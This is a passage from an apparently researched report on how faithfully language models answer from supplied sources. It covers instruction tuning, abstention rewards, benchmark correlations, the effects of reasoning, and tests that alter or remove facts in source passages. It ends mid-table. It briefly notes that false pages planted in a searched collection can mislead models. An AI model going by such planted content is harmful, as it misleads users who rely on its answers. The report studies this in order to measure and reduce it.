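We can also see what instruction training does by comparing a *base model*, which has had only the first pass of training, with the version its developer trained to follow instructions. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* for models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They replaced each of 3,462 facts with a false statement, which they worded in 19 ways.

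After a statement such as "The capital of France is London", each model had to say whether Paris is the capital of France and then whether London is. Answering no and then yes counted as accepting the statement, while yes and then no counted as keeping to memory. The score is the number of accepted statements divided by the total for these two outcomes, counting only facts that the model had got right without the statement.

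Base models generally accepted false statements at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions did. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose instruction-tuned version accepted them 18 points more often. Du and colleagues suggest that instruction training makes a model attend more to instructions and examples in the prompt, but that should probably make it accept more false statements. A simpler possibility is that instruction training teaches a model to correct users who are wrong, which people generally want from an assistant.

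None of these prompts told the model to treat the statement as its only source, so the experiment measures default behaviour. A model that follows instructions well could be sceptical of the statement by default and still rely on it when told to. But the result does mean that a source-only instruction has more scepticism to override in a tuned model than in a base one. Most people have to use a tuned model anyway, because base models are poor at answering requests.

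### Rewarding answers and abstentions together

Instructions to abstain often fail. Zhang and colleagues tested 39 models on pairs of passages, one with the needed evidence and one without, and told them to use only the passage and to reply "I don't know" if it was insufficient. For 35 of the models, answering without evidence was clearly the more common mistake. The researchers suspect that post-training is partly responsible, because it often rewards only correct answers and scores an abstention as an error.

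They then trained small models with rewards for both behaviours:

| Passage | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the evidence | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Lacks the evidence | −1 | −1 | +1 |

When the passage lacks the evidence, even a correct answer loses a point, because it can only have come from stored knowledge or luck.

Training worked well when the data included two versions of the passage for each question, one with the evidence and one without. Llama 3.1 8B went from handling 45% of these pairs correctly to 75%, answering when the evidence was present and abstaining when it was missing.

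Training failed badly when passages with the answer were paired with one type of question and passages without it with another. In one run, the questions with evidence all needed a single fact, and those without it all needed several facts combined. Llama 3.1 8B learned to tell the question types apart instead of checking for evidence. It then abstained on 96% of the several-fact questions whose passage held the answer, and answered 83% of the single-fact questions whose passage didn't. A company that builds its own training set could easily make this mistake, for example by taking answerable questions from its help desk and generating the unanswerable ones with a program.

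*GRACE* (2026) also uses rewards to train models to ground their answers and recognise missing evidence, and reports that a 4-billion-parameter model outperformed much larger ones after training on 2,000 labelled examples. Like Zhang and colleagues, it warns about simple rewards, because rewarding only the final result can distort how a model judges whether its passages are sufficient. It differs, however, in letting the model give a tentative answer with a clear disclaimer when evidence is missing. Many users would welcome that, but it would be a fault under Mohammadi's rule against a hedge followed by a claim.

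### Do IFEval and IFBench scores predict grounding?

To estimate a model's grounding from its published instruction-following score, a buyer would need to know how the two are correlated. No one seems to have published a correlation between either IFEval or IFBench and a grounding benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues report enough data to calculate one from a small sample. They ran IFEval on three models before and after several kinds of faithfulness training. The table shows the three models with matched passages, and Llama 3.1 8B after the run that went wrong.

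| Model | Training | IFEval (%) | Pairs handled properly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 76.9 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Matched passages | 77.8 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mismatched passages | 79.5 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 73.0 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Matched passages | 74.8 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 82.8 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Matched passages | 83.6 | 74.0 |

The version of Llama 3.1 8B that handled only 12% of the pairs properly has a higher IFEval score than the version that handled 75%. IFEval has about 540 prompts, which gives each score a margin of error of around 3.5 points. All three Llama 3.1 scores are therefore effectively the same, even though one version had improved greatly at handling the pairs and another had become much worse.

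Each of the three models had one training run with matched passages and two with mismatched ones, producing nine trained versions. Across these versions, the correlation between the change in IFEval and the change in pairs handled properly is −0.17, which is close to zero. The nine versions come from only three small models, the IFEval changes are mostly noise, and the training targeted abstention rather than limits in general. The result shows that grounding can change a great deal while IFEval barely changes, but it can't show how the two scores correlate across commercial models.

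For those, the nearest substitute is the Hong Kong study, whose faithfulness score counts missed requirements and wrong formats. Across the seven models in both that study and FACTS Grounding, the rank correlation between that score and grounding is about −0.2. With so few models, the true value could be anywhere from roughly −0.8 to 0.7.

Differences in model size can inflate a correlation calculated over a long list of models. *IFMTBench* (2026), a test of following instructions while translating, reports that its scores for 15 models had rank correlations of 0.92 with IFEval and 0.87 with IFBench. Among the top eight models, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.55, and with so few models neither is statistically significant. Much of the agreement across all 15 arose because large models outscored small ones on all three tests. The lower figures matter to someone choosing a model, who usually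 has a shortlist of good ones. If IFEval is a weak guide to how good models rank at following instructions in translation, it is unlikely to be a better guide to grounding, which is further from what it tests.

IFEval has also become too easy to separate the best models. GPT-5 scores 95.9%, according to *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), which questions how well such scores carry over to real use, since rewording a prompt can change the result. The grounding scores of the 15 models in the December table span 45 points, and a test on which strong models score in the nineties can't explain a spread that wide.

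The best models are further from a perfect score on IFBench. The research institute Ai2 reports that IFBench scores cluster by model family, and that training for coding and tool use rarely improves a model's ability to follow complex instructions. If the skill is that narrow, a high IFBench score is good evidence that a model will keep to three sentences or three bullet points, but weak evidence that it will answer only from the source it is given.

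### How much the wording of the instruction matters

Changing the prompt is much easier than changing the model, and it sometimes helps a lot. Bi and colleagues compared their training with two ways of rewording the prompt. One asks for the answer according to the given text. The other presents the passage as something a person said, asks for the answer in that person's opinion, and adds an instruction to read the information first. The table shows how often each model gave the altered passage's answer to single-fact questions.

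| Model | Plain prompt (%) | "According to the text" (%) | Opinion and instruction (%) | Plain prompt after Context-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 72.0 | 77.3 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 25.7 | 32.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 44.4 | 60.3 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 38.3 | 58.0 | 74.3 |

Rewording the prompt more than doubled Qwen2's score, but the same changes made Llama 3 worse. On another set of questions, asking for the answer according to the text seemed to help Llama 3, raising its score from 61% to 86%. But 56% of its answers contained the real-world answer, so at least 42% (86 + 56 − 100) must have contained both that and the passage's answer. The model often reported what the passage stated and then added the fact from memory, which a source-only instruction forbids.

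Du and colleagues' results on phrasing seem to contradict the table, probably because the questions differed. Models were more likely to accept a false statement if it was a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France") or cited an authority, and less likely to accept it as somebody's belief ("My brother believes…"). Yet presenting a passage as someone's opinion made three of Bi and colleagues' four models more faithful. Du and colleagues asked what is true, and a brother's belief is weak evidence of that. In the opinion prompt, the question is what the speaker thinks, which the model can answer without believing the speaker.

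The same approach suits a source-only instruction. Adding "according to the notice" to "How long is the course?" makes it a question about what the notice says. Without that phrase, the question is about the world, and the model may draw on everything it knows. This rewording turns the "according to P" test for grounding into a question. It is easy to try, but Llama 3's results are a good reason to check it on the model in question.

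A clear instruction can still fail if training has pushed the model toward the opposite behavior. Goyal and colleagues explicitly told their models to prioritize the passage over their own knowledge, but the models still relied on it less as training went on. Wu and colleagues' model had been instructed in every document task to add no new information, but it still added some.

*When Context Misleads* (2026) deals with this by changing how the model picks its words. If the instruction is to answer truthfully and the passage is misleading, the method shifts the output towards the model's stored knowledge. If the instruction is to follow the passage strictly, it keeps the output close to the passage or moves it closer. The method needs the model's word probabilities, so it suits openly downloadable models better than most commercial services.

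These experiments mostly used small models and passages with altered facts, so they are weak evidence about how a current commercial model will respond to a reworded instruction. They also varied the instruction's wording but not its position in the prompt. With a long document, it may matter whether the instruction comes before the text, after it, or both. An organisation can test this by running the same questions with each placement.

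## Does reasoning help or harm faithfulness?

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, which could make it more faithful. Suppose a visitor who turns 18 on 10 May asks whether she can run the Harrowby Marathon. The notice sets a minimum age of 18 and puts the race on the first Sunday in May. That Sunday falls on the 7th at the latest, so she would still be 17. A model that works through the dates first is more likely to get this right than one that answers at once, and it can check its draft against the notice before replying.

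But reasoning can also bring in outside facts. The model may recall that a standard marathon is 42.195 kilometres, or that most races charge for entry, and include either in its answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they already store. In models built to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not produce without thinking. This helps in a quiz, but a model told to answer only from a source then has more facts to leave out.

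### DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3

The best-known evidence that reasoning harms faithfulness is Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, from early 2025. It compared R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on its ordinary model V3, with V3 itself on Vectara's first test set of short articles. The table shows the share of summaries that each judge marked as unsupported. The last three rows use pairs of judge models with Google's FACTS method.

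| Judge | R1 (%) | V3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM, Vectara's classifier | 14.3 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37 | 2.99 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09 | 1.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89 | 2.69 |

R1 does worse than V3 in every row. The gap is 10.4 points with HHEM but only 1.1 to 1.4 points with the other judges, and gaps that small could be chance. Even the median HHEM scores were close, at 0.91 for R1 and 0.93 for V3, but R1's scores varied much more, so more of them fell below the cut-off of 0.5. Length doesn't explain this, because R1's summaries were slightly shorter than V3's.

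Vectara's follow-up, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, tested whether reasoning caused R1's hallucinations. Vectara gave V3 the reasoning R1 had produced for each article and told V3 to use it in writing the summary. V3's hallucination rate was then 3.3%, about the same as before. In a separate test, Vectara added "Let's think step-by-step" to V3's prompt, and the rate fell to 1.5%.

R1's reasoning did no damage when V3 wrote the summary, and V3 did better when it reasoned for itself. V3 may have ignored anything in R1's reasoning that didn't belong in a summary. The experiment therefore suggests that reasoning itself doesn't harm faithfulness, but it doesn't show whether the training that taught R1 to reason also changed how it writes.

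Vectara then asked five people to check both models' summaries of 50 articles for which HHEM had passed one summary and failed the other.

| | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a hallucination | 46 | 19 |
| Of these, benign | 33 | 7 |
| Of these, not benign | 13 | 12 |

R1 produced 27 more faulty summaries than V3, and benign additions account for 26 of them. The two models were level on more serious errors. Vectara called R1's habit of adding such details "overhelping". In one case, the article named the hosts of a television show, *Weekly Idol*, and R1 added that the show was South Korean. In another, police had found plants in "an elaborate grow house", and R1 wrote that the plants were cannabis. Both additions were true, but the second would bother a lawyer summarising a police statement, even if few readers of a news digest would mind it.

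The 50 articles were not a random sample, and Vectara warns that the 72% benign share of R1's errors may be inflated. Still, overhelping explains why the judges disagreed so much about the size of the gap. On R1's 50 summaries, a judge model with the FACTS prompt matched the human annotators only 17% of the time, compared with 88% for HHEM and 8% for a judge that passed every summary. Vectara sells HHEM, so it has an interest in this result, but the pattern makes sense. A judge model may miss that the article never says *Weekly Idol* is South Korean if that fact was in its training data. R1 looks much worse than V3 if true additions count as errors, as they do under a source-only instruction, and only slightly worse if they don't.

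In Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates alarmingly more than other AI models* (2025), Ofer Mendelevitch, Vectara's head of developer relations, blamed R1's post-training. He said that a developer who trains a model to reason also has to maintain its other abilities, and that DeepSeek had not done this well enough. He expected the company to fix it soon.

Later results fit his view. By August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed hallucination rates of 7.7% for a newer R1 and 8.0% for a newer V3. The gap had closed, although partly because V3 had become worse. The original gap should have persisted if reasoning itself had caused it.

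### Why comparing different models cannot settle the question

Other reasoning models have done very well. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, had a hallucination rate of 0.8% on Vectara's first test set, one of the lowest on the list. Reasoning models take both the top and the bottom places on FACTS Grounding.

Vectara's follow-up also lists three other pairs from the first test set. The reasoning model had the higher rate in each, but the details weaken the pattern:

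- **GPT-4o and o1:** The rates were 1.5% and 2.4% with HHEM, but the FACTS judges put o1 ahead by about half a point. That is roughly five summaries in a thousand, so neither result means much.
- **Gemini 2.0 Flash and its thinking version:** The rates were 1.3% and 1.8%, which could also be chance.
- **Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B-Preview:** The rates were 3.0% and 16.1%, a large gap. But QwQ's summaries averaged 202 words and Qwen2.5's averaged 68, so QwQ had far more chances to make a mistake.

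A low hallucination rate on one test may not carry over to another. On FaithJudge's harder sources, the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a rate of 12.5% for o3-mini-high and 9.8% for the newer R1. That difference could be due to chance, whereas on Vectara's first set R1's rate was almost ten times as high as o3-mini's. The FaithJudge result is more notable because o3-mini-high was also the judge.

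Two models from the same company can differ in size, training data and writing style as well as in whether they reason. Even R1 and V3, which share a base, had different post-training. A fair test has to use one model and change only how much it reasons, but such tests are rare. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on errors in reasoning models, found no matched comparison in 58 reviewed sources that established that a method for improving reasoning had made a model less factually reliable. This reflects a lack of evidence and doesn't show that reasoning is safe.

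### Changing how much one model reasons

Vectara's August 2025 leaderboard includes three models at more than one setting. Vectara calculated the rates on the 831 articles that every model had summarised.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 4.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | High | 1.4 |
| o4-mini | Low | 6.8 |
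| o4-mini | Default | 4.6 |
| o4-mini | High | 5.1 |

Reasoning made no difference to Claude. It clearly helped GPT-5, whose rate fell by 3.5 points with a margin of error of about 1.7, even though its summaries became longer. For o4-mini, the improvement from low to default reasoning effort is borderline, and the difference between default and high is noise.

Readers of a published score therefore need to know which reasoning setting produced it. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gave GPT-5's hallucination rate as 1.4%, which matches the high setting. A company that runs GPT-5 at minimal effort to save money could expect more than three times as many faulty summaries of the same articles as it would get at the high setting.

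However, Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, found that GPT-5's summaries became less faithful as its reasoning effort rose from minimal to high. They tested it on 100 how-to articles, 100 scientific papers and 100 tables, and measured faithfulness with two automatic metrics, AlignScore and SummaC. Similarity to human-written summaries stayed the same. They think faithfulness fell because the model "over-thinks" and fills gaps that the source leaves open.

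They then varied the number of tokens that Gemini 2.5 Flash could spend on thinking. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Thinking budget | AlignScore, news | AlignScore, papers | SummaC, news | SummaC, papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 256 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 1,024 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

A small thinking budget gave the best AlignScore in both columns. On scientific papers, though, the largest budget had the worst AlignScore and the best SummaC. Because the two measures conflict on the same summaries, neither is a reliable guide to choosing a setting. The GPT-5 result is better supported because both measures fell, but each setting was run only once on each document.

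Vectara's source material and prompt may explain why its GPT-5 result conflicts with Yuan and Zhang's. Vectara used mostly short news articles, which leave few gaps to fill, and explicitly told the model to stick to the passage. The different scoring models may also matter. On present evidence, more reasoning effort can raise or lower faithfulness, even within one model.

The evidence is less favourable to reasoning when the right response is to abstain. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 13 models with thinking on and off, using 300 questions about items added to the video game *Minecraft* after the date of the pages the models could search. Without any pages, thinking made 8 of the 13 models significantly less likely to say that they didn't know, and none more likely. Models often denied that the item existed instead. With pages, the effect of thinking varied by model.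 The test allowed models to use stored knowledge, so a strict instruction to answer only from the pages might change the result.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) also varied how long models could reason. On science and maths questions, longer reasoning generally made two models more accurate but less likely to abstain. The models may still have detected that information was missing. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models identified missing information early in their reasoning, yet wrote at length when they should have abstained. For example, a model asked for the Harrowby entry fee may detect early that the notice doesn't give one, and still estimate it.

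More reasoning effort can make one model more likely to decline a question and another more likely to answer it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested models at different levels of effort on factual questions they had to answer from memory. In 93% of the cases where Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer at higher effort, it declined to answer rather than answering correctly. Of the new errors gpt-oss-20b made at higher effort, 95% were on questions it had declined at lower effort.

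### Reasoning and explicit limits

A source-only instruction limits what the model may write, so it matters whether reasoning makes models worse at following limits in general. Two 2025 studies found that it often does.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, gave 14 models the IFEval prompts and 1,150 instructions from ComplexBench, which are more complex. Each model answered once normally and once with an added instruction to reason step by step. With that instruction, 13 models did worse on IFEval and all 14 did worse on ComplexBench. On IFEval, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 86.5% to 79.5%.

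Asking an ordinary model to reason is different from using a model trained to do it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval with its built-in thinking off and 90.2% with it on, a difference well within chance. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%. The large losses in this study came from prompting models to reason, so they are weak evidence about a current model's own thinking mode.

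Li and colleagues read more than 1,500 of the items to see what reasoning had changed. Reasoning helped with exact formats and with counting, such as using exactly 15 capitalised words. It hurt when the model focused on content and missed a simple limit, or when it added something meant to help. For example, some models added commentary when told to reply only with a quotation, much like R1's overhelping.

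They also measured how much attention the model gave to the limits while it wrote its answer. If C is the set of tokens in the prompt that state the limits, and aⱼ is the attention given to token j, then

constraint attention = (1 / |C|) × Σ aⱼ, summed over the tokens in C

In the small model they examined most closely, this attention usually fell after reasoning, and on average it fell further when reasoning had made the answer worse. This correlation doesn't prove that the lost attention caused the failures.

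Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested 23 reasoning models on 420 maths problems with one to three added instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The best model, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction in 50.7% of its answers.

The researchers then trained ordinary models to reason, to compare each one before and after. After imitating worked solutions and then training on rewards for correct answers, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 13.6% to 32.8% on maths, but the share of its answers that met every limit fell from 16.0% to 7.6%. Results for three other models mostly moved in the same direction, but the changes were small enough to be chance. Before the training, all four models met every limit in 16% of their answers or fewer, so this is weak evidence about models that already meet limits well.

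Fu and colleagues also found that models followed instructions less well when they reasoned for longer. Hard problems could explain this, because they require more reasoning and may also draw attention away from the instructions. To rule this out, the researchers made one small model reason for longer on the same problems by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. It followed instructions steadily less well. Li and colleagues, however, found no meaningful link between the length of reasoning and instruction following on everyday requests. Longer reasoning may therefore do harm mainly when a model continues well past the point where it would naturally stop.

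Repeating the limits at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 43.8% to 59.3%, though its maths accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Users of commercial models usually can't insert text into the reasoning, but they can send the draft back with the source-only instruction and ask for corrections. Li and colleagues tried a similar second pass, in which the model reviewed its own reasoning and answer. This improved 11 of 14 models on IFEval but made 10 of 14 worse on the more complex instructions, so a second pass is worth testing before anyone relies on it.

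A newer test, *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), compares five model families with thinking on and off over long conversations. Thinking generally improved how well models remembered and located information, but brought almost no gain in what the test calls action suppression. The test does not directly replicate the 2025 studies, and it found little or no harm from thinking. Its results suggest that thinking helps a model find the right passage more than it helps the model refrain from an action.

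### How the training recipe matters

If R1's problem came from its training, the kind of training should matter. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared three ways to make a reasoning model:

- **Examples, then rewards:** The model first imitates long worked solutions, then trains on rewards for correct answers. DeepSeek made R1 this way.
- **Rewards only:** The model trains on rewards without seeing worked solutions first.
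- **Examples only:** The model imitates solutions, usually from a stronger reasoning model. Developers often make small reasoning models this way because it is cheap.

On factual questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA, all four reasoning models trained with the full recipe were more accurate than their non-reasoning counterparts. Most of the other reasoning models were less accurate than their counterparts on at least one of the two collections. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 45.4% to 15.5% for MiMo-7B, which was trained on rewards only, and from 63.2% to 47.2% for a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on examples only.

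Yao and colleagues traced the losses partly to some models repeating the same flawed reasoning in different words, and some giving final answers that didn't match their reasoning. Such a mismatch could also make answers less faithful to a source, because a model might find the right sentence in a document while reasoning and then give a different answer.

But the study measures factuality. TriviaQA normally comes with passages, and the researchers removed them so that the models had to answer from memory. Applying the results to grounding would be misleading, as R1 shows. It had the full recipe and beat V3 on both collections, scoring 28.5% to V3's 23.8% on SimpleQA. But it was worse than V3 at keeping to an article, and a model that recalls more facts has more it can add to what the article says.

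### What to expect from different tasks

Reasoning can make models worse at exact quotation. *RecaLLM* (2026) tested models with a list of entries in the prompt. When asked only to copy out the value for a given entry, Llama 3.1 8B was right 80.6% of the time. In a harder version, it first had to solve a maths problem to learn which entry to look up. Even in cases with a correct solution, and with the start of the right entry supplied, it copied the value correctly only 40.7% of the time. The effect may be smaller in larger models, but someone who needs clauses copied from a contract should try low reasoning effort first and have a program check that each quotation appears in the source.

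Reasoning is optional for summaries of short documents. On Vectara's articles, V3 with a step-by-step prompt and GPT-5 at high effort both improved, while Claude stayed the same. Elaborate prompts are riskier. Yuan and Zhang tried eight ways of making GPT-4.1 reason in explicit steps, and most scored lower on faithfulness than a plain request. One method divided up an article about cutting vegetables, summarised each part, and combined the summaries. The article recommended two to three inches for cooking and allowed longer pieces for eating raw, but the combined summary gave two to three inches for everything.

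Reasoning can help most when a model has to combine several passages. In *IRB* (2026), reasoning models gave fewer wrong answers than their non-reasoning counterparts, especially when the search had returned the wrong text. DeepSeek-R1 was the best model at declining unanswerable questions on the multi-document part of *RefusalBench*, but it declined correctly only 47.4% of the time.

However, a correct answer doesn't show that the model used the passages. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) examined small models trained to search and reason, and rewarded only for correct final answers. On questions that required several facts, the best model scored 0.59 out of 1 for how faithful its reasoning was to the search results. Models that answered more questions correctly were not necessarily more faithful. For this kind of work, it makes sense to turn reasoning on, require a citation for each claim, and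 check the citations.

The evidence on long documents conflicts. Yuan and Zhang found that the faithfulness advantage of o1, o3 and GPT-5 over GPT-4.1 was clearest on longer texts, and human raters also preferred GPT-5 for faithfulness over four GPT-4.1 set-ups. But the longest texts in that study averaged about 6,500 tokens. On Vectara's newer set, which has documents of up to 32,000 tokens, several leading reasoning models had hallucination rates above 10%.

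One possible reason is that models reason less when the prompt is long. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on maths problems with and without a long input. With the long input, the model's reasoning shrank from about 8,000 tokens to 3,800 (53%), while its answers with thinking off shrank by only 19%. If the same happens with contracts or manuals, a high-effort setting may lead to less checking than a buyer expects. Many services report how many reasoning tokens each answer used, so buyers can check whether this happens.

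## What models do when the source is wrong or lacks the answer

With most documents, nobody can tell from an answer whether the model read a fact or remembered it. If the Harrowby notice gave the standard marathon length of 42.195 kilometres, a model that ignored the notice would still give the right figure, and a judge would mark the answer as grounded. The fault would appear only if the race were an unusual length or a visitor asked about something the notice left out.

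Researchers use two kinds of test to tell whether a model is answering from the source or from memory. In a *conflict test*, they change a fact in the source so that it contradicts the model's memory. In a *missing-answer test*, they supply sources that don't contain the answer, so any answer the model gives must come from memory or a guess.

### Changing a fact in the source

A conflict test usually starts by asking each question without a source and keeping the ones the model gets right. The model then receives a passage in which that fact is different. C is the number of answers that follow the passage, and M is the number that keep to memory. Du and colleagues call their score the *context-following rate*:

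context-following rate = C / (C + M)

Suppose a model receives 100 altered passages and gives the passage's answer on 60, answers from memory on 20, and gives both answers or declines on the other 20. Its context-following rate is 60/80, or 75%, because the rate excludes the last group. Another model gives the passage's answer on 30, answers from memory on 10, and gives both answers or declines on 60. Its rate is also 75%, although it gave the passage's answer half as often. The rate therefore means little unless researchers also report how many answers it excludes.

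Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, divide by all the questions the model had answered correctly without a source, which would give these two models 60% and 30%. They call the result the *misleading rate* because they count adopting a false answer as a failure. They gave 15 systems general-knowledge questions from three collections, changing one statement in the supplied documents to support a false answer, and tested each system under a strict and a soft instruction. The strict instruction tells the model to treat the documents as "the primary source of truth", even if they appear mistaken. The soft one lets the model prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflict with well-known facts.

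The table shows the misleading rate for some of the systems on one collection, averaged over three positions of the altered fact. Search-R1 is a model trained with rewards to search for answers, but here, like the other systems, it received fixed documents.

| System | Strict instruction (%) | Soft instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3 | 8.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 22.3 | 7.5 |
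| Llama 3 8B | 38.3 | 26.0 |
| Search-R1 | 49.6 | 41.3 |

The strict instruction raised the rate for every system, by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 points depending on the collection. In one case, the true answer was *Tomb Raider*, but the altered document supported *Uncharted*. Llama 3 8B answered *Tomb Raider* under the soft instruction and *Uncharted* under the strict one.

The strict rates are worryingly low for someone who needs a model to follow a source-only instruction. GPT-5.6 gave the document's answer to a fifth of these questions. The rest include answers from memory and answers that matched neither version. If half of the rest came from memory, the model's context-following rate would be about 34%.

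The test probably overstates how often models disobey. "Primary source" is weaker than "only source", and the unaltered documents supplied with the altered one may have supported the true answer. Human annotators also found flaws in about 12% of a sample of altered passages, such as failing to support the false answer clearly. But these flaws would have to be far more common to explain most of the remaining answers.

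### What makes a model more likely to follow the source

A model follows a source less often when it is already confident in its own answer. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), an earlier conflict test, measured this confidence by the probability a model gave to its original answer. Models adopted the source's altered fact more often when that probability was lower.

Zhou and colleagues' results on medical questions fit this pattern. Without a source, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 583 of 1,000 English exam questions and 412 of 1,000 Chinese ones. Under the strict instruction, it then adopted the false answer on 42% of the English questions it had got right and 49% of the Chinese ones. Qwen3-8B did slightly better in Chinese without a source, and it adopted the false answer slightly less often in Chinese. However, the two languages had different questions. The exams were also multiple choice,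 so more of a weaker model's correct answers will have been lucky guesses, which a false source can change more easily.

Stronger beliefs may also explain why large models often follow altered sources less than small ones. Du and colleagues found this pattern in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, where the smallest instruction-tuned Gemma accepted almost every false statement. But the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models followed the statements at a high rate at every size. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) also found that larger models were not necessarily more faithful in *FaithEval*, an earlier test with altered, contradictory and unanswerable passages.

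Bi and colleagues report more extreme results. With a plain prompt and one altered fact, Llama 2 7B had a context-following rate of about 71%, compared with 46% for GPT-4, 36% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 18% for GPT-4o. The rate excludes answers that matched neither the passage nor the real fact, which made up about 31% of GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o's rate fell to about 5% when a question depended on several altered facts.

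These passages were unusually implausible. Bi and colleagues chose subjects from the most visited pages on Wikipedia, so that models would have learned the real facts well, and then replaced those facts with others of the same type. One passage made Željko Komšić president of the United States. A model that doesn't answer from such a passage may still answer from a contract with an unexpected notice period.

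*ClashEval* tested the effect of plausibility by changing facts in sources, such as drug doses, by small or absurd amounts. The six models it tested adopted the false information over their own correct answer more than 60% of the time, but less often the further it was from the truth. Models are therefore most likely to pass on small errors, which are also the hardest for readers to notice.

Du and colleagues found that models were more likely to accept a false statement when the prompt used commands, appeals to authority or formal wording, or spoke to the model as if to a child. Questions and hedges such as "might be" made acceptance less likely.

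Some of this is careful reading. Neither "The capital of France might be London" nor "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" supports the claim that London is the capital of France. A model that answers "no" after reading either one may be following the source's exact wording rather than relying on memory. Documents mostly state things outright, so the results for plain, formal and authoritative statements are better evidence of how models treat them.

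The position of the false answer in the passage had a smaller effect. Under the strict instruction, two models that Zhou and colleagues tested on 300 questions adopted the false answer about 10 percentage points more often when it came at the end of the passage than in the middle. A conflict test that always puts the false answer in the last sentence would therefore make models look more obedient than one that puts it in the middle.

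### Should a model follow a source that is wrong?

Bi and colleagues count a model that repeats a false passage as faithful, while Zhou and colleagues count it as misled. GPT-4o's tendency to keep its own answer when a passage contradicts it is therefore a defect by the standard of Bi and colleagues, but it lowers the model's misleading rate. What "robust" or "faithful" means in a conflict test depends on which answer the test counts as correct.

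The argument for following a source-only instruction is that people who give one usually have a reason. Their documents may be private, newer than the model's training data, or binding even when they differ from common practice. A contract with a 40-day notice period requires 40 days' notice, even if 30 is usual. If the model silently substitutes the usual figure, the reader can't tell and has no document to check it against.

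The case against answering strictly from the source is that most people who ask a question want the truth. A nurse who asks for a dose, for example, does not want a misprint repeated with confidence. On the English medical questions, GPT-5.6 adopted the source's false answer 21% of the time under the strict instruction and 10% under the soft one. The same problem arises if someone plants a false page in a collection that a model searches.

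Whether a model gives more true answers by following the source or its own memory depends on how often the source is right when the two disagree. Conflict tests can't measure this, because researchers make the source wrong every time and keep only questions the model had already answered correctly. Suppose a company's files disagree with a model's memory 1,000 times, 900 of them because the memory is out of date and 100 because the files contain errors. The model would give 900 true answers if it always followed the files, compared with 100 if it always followed its memory. For web pages about well-known facts, the proportions could easily be reversed.

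To see whether the strict instruction had a benefit, Zhou and colleagues gave two 8-billion-parameter models 500 trivia questions with both altered and unaltered documents. On questions the models had answered correctly from memory, the strict instruction raised the adoption of false answers by 14.0 and 9.7 points. On questions they had got wrong, it didn't clearly help them take the right answer from an unaltered document. These results support the soft instruction for trivia, but they are much weaker evidence about private files, where the model has no memory worth preferring to the document.

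A model can also report what the source states and add a warning, as in "The notice gives the course as 40 kilometres, which is shorter than a standard marathon." This helps both a runner who needs the actual length and an organiser who mistyped it. But the comparison comes from outside the notice, so a strict judge would fail the answer. People who want such warnings have to allow them in the instruction, preferably in a separate note so that readers can tell the source's claims from the model's. Zhou and colleagues' results don't show how often models would give a warning, because their prompt required a single short answer.

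### Removing the answer

When the source lacks the answer, people disagree less about what a model should do under a source-only instruction. The model should abstain, but only when the answer really is missing.

In GaRAGe, Sorodoc and colleagues measured how often models abstained on the 427 questions whose passages lacked an adequate answer, and on the other 1,939. The table shows the results for some of the models.

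| Model | Abstained when the answer was missing (%) | Abstained when it was present (%) |
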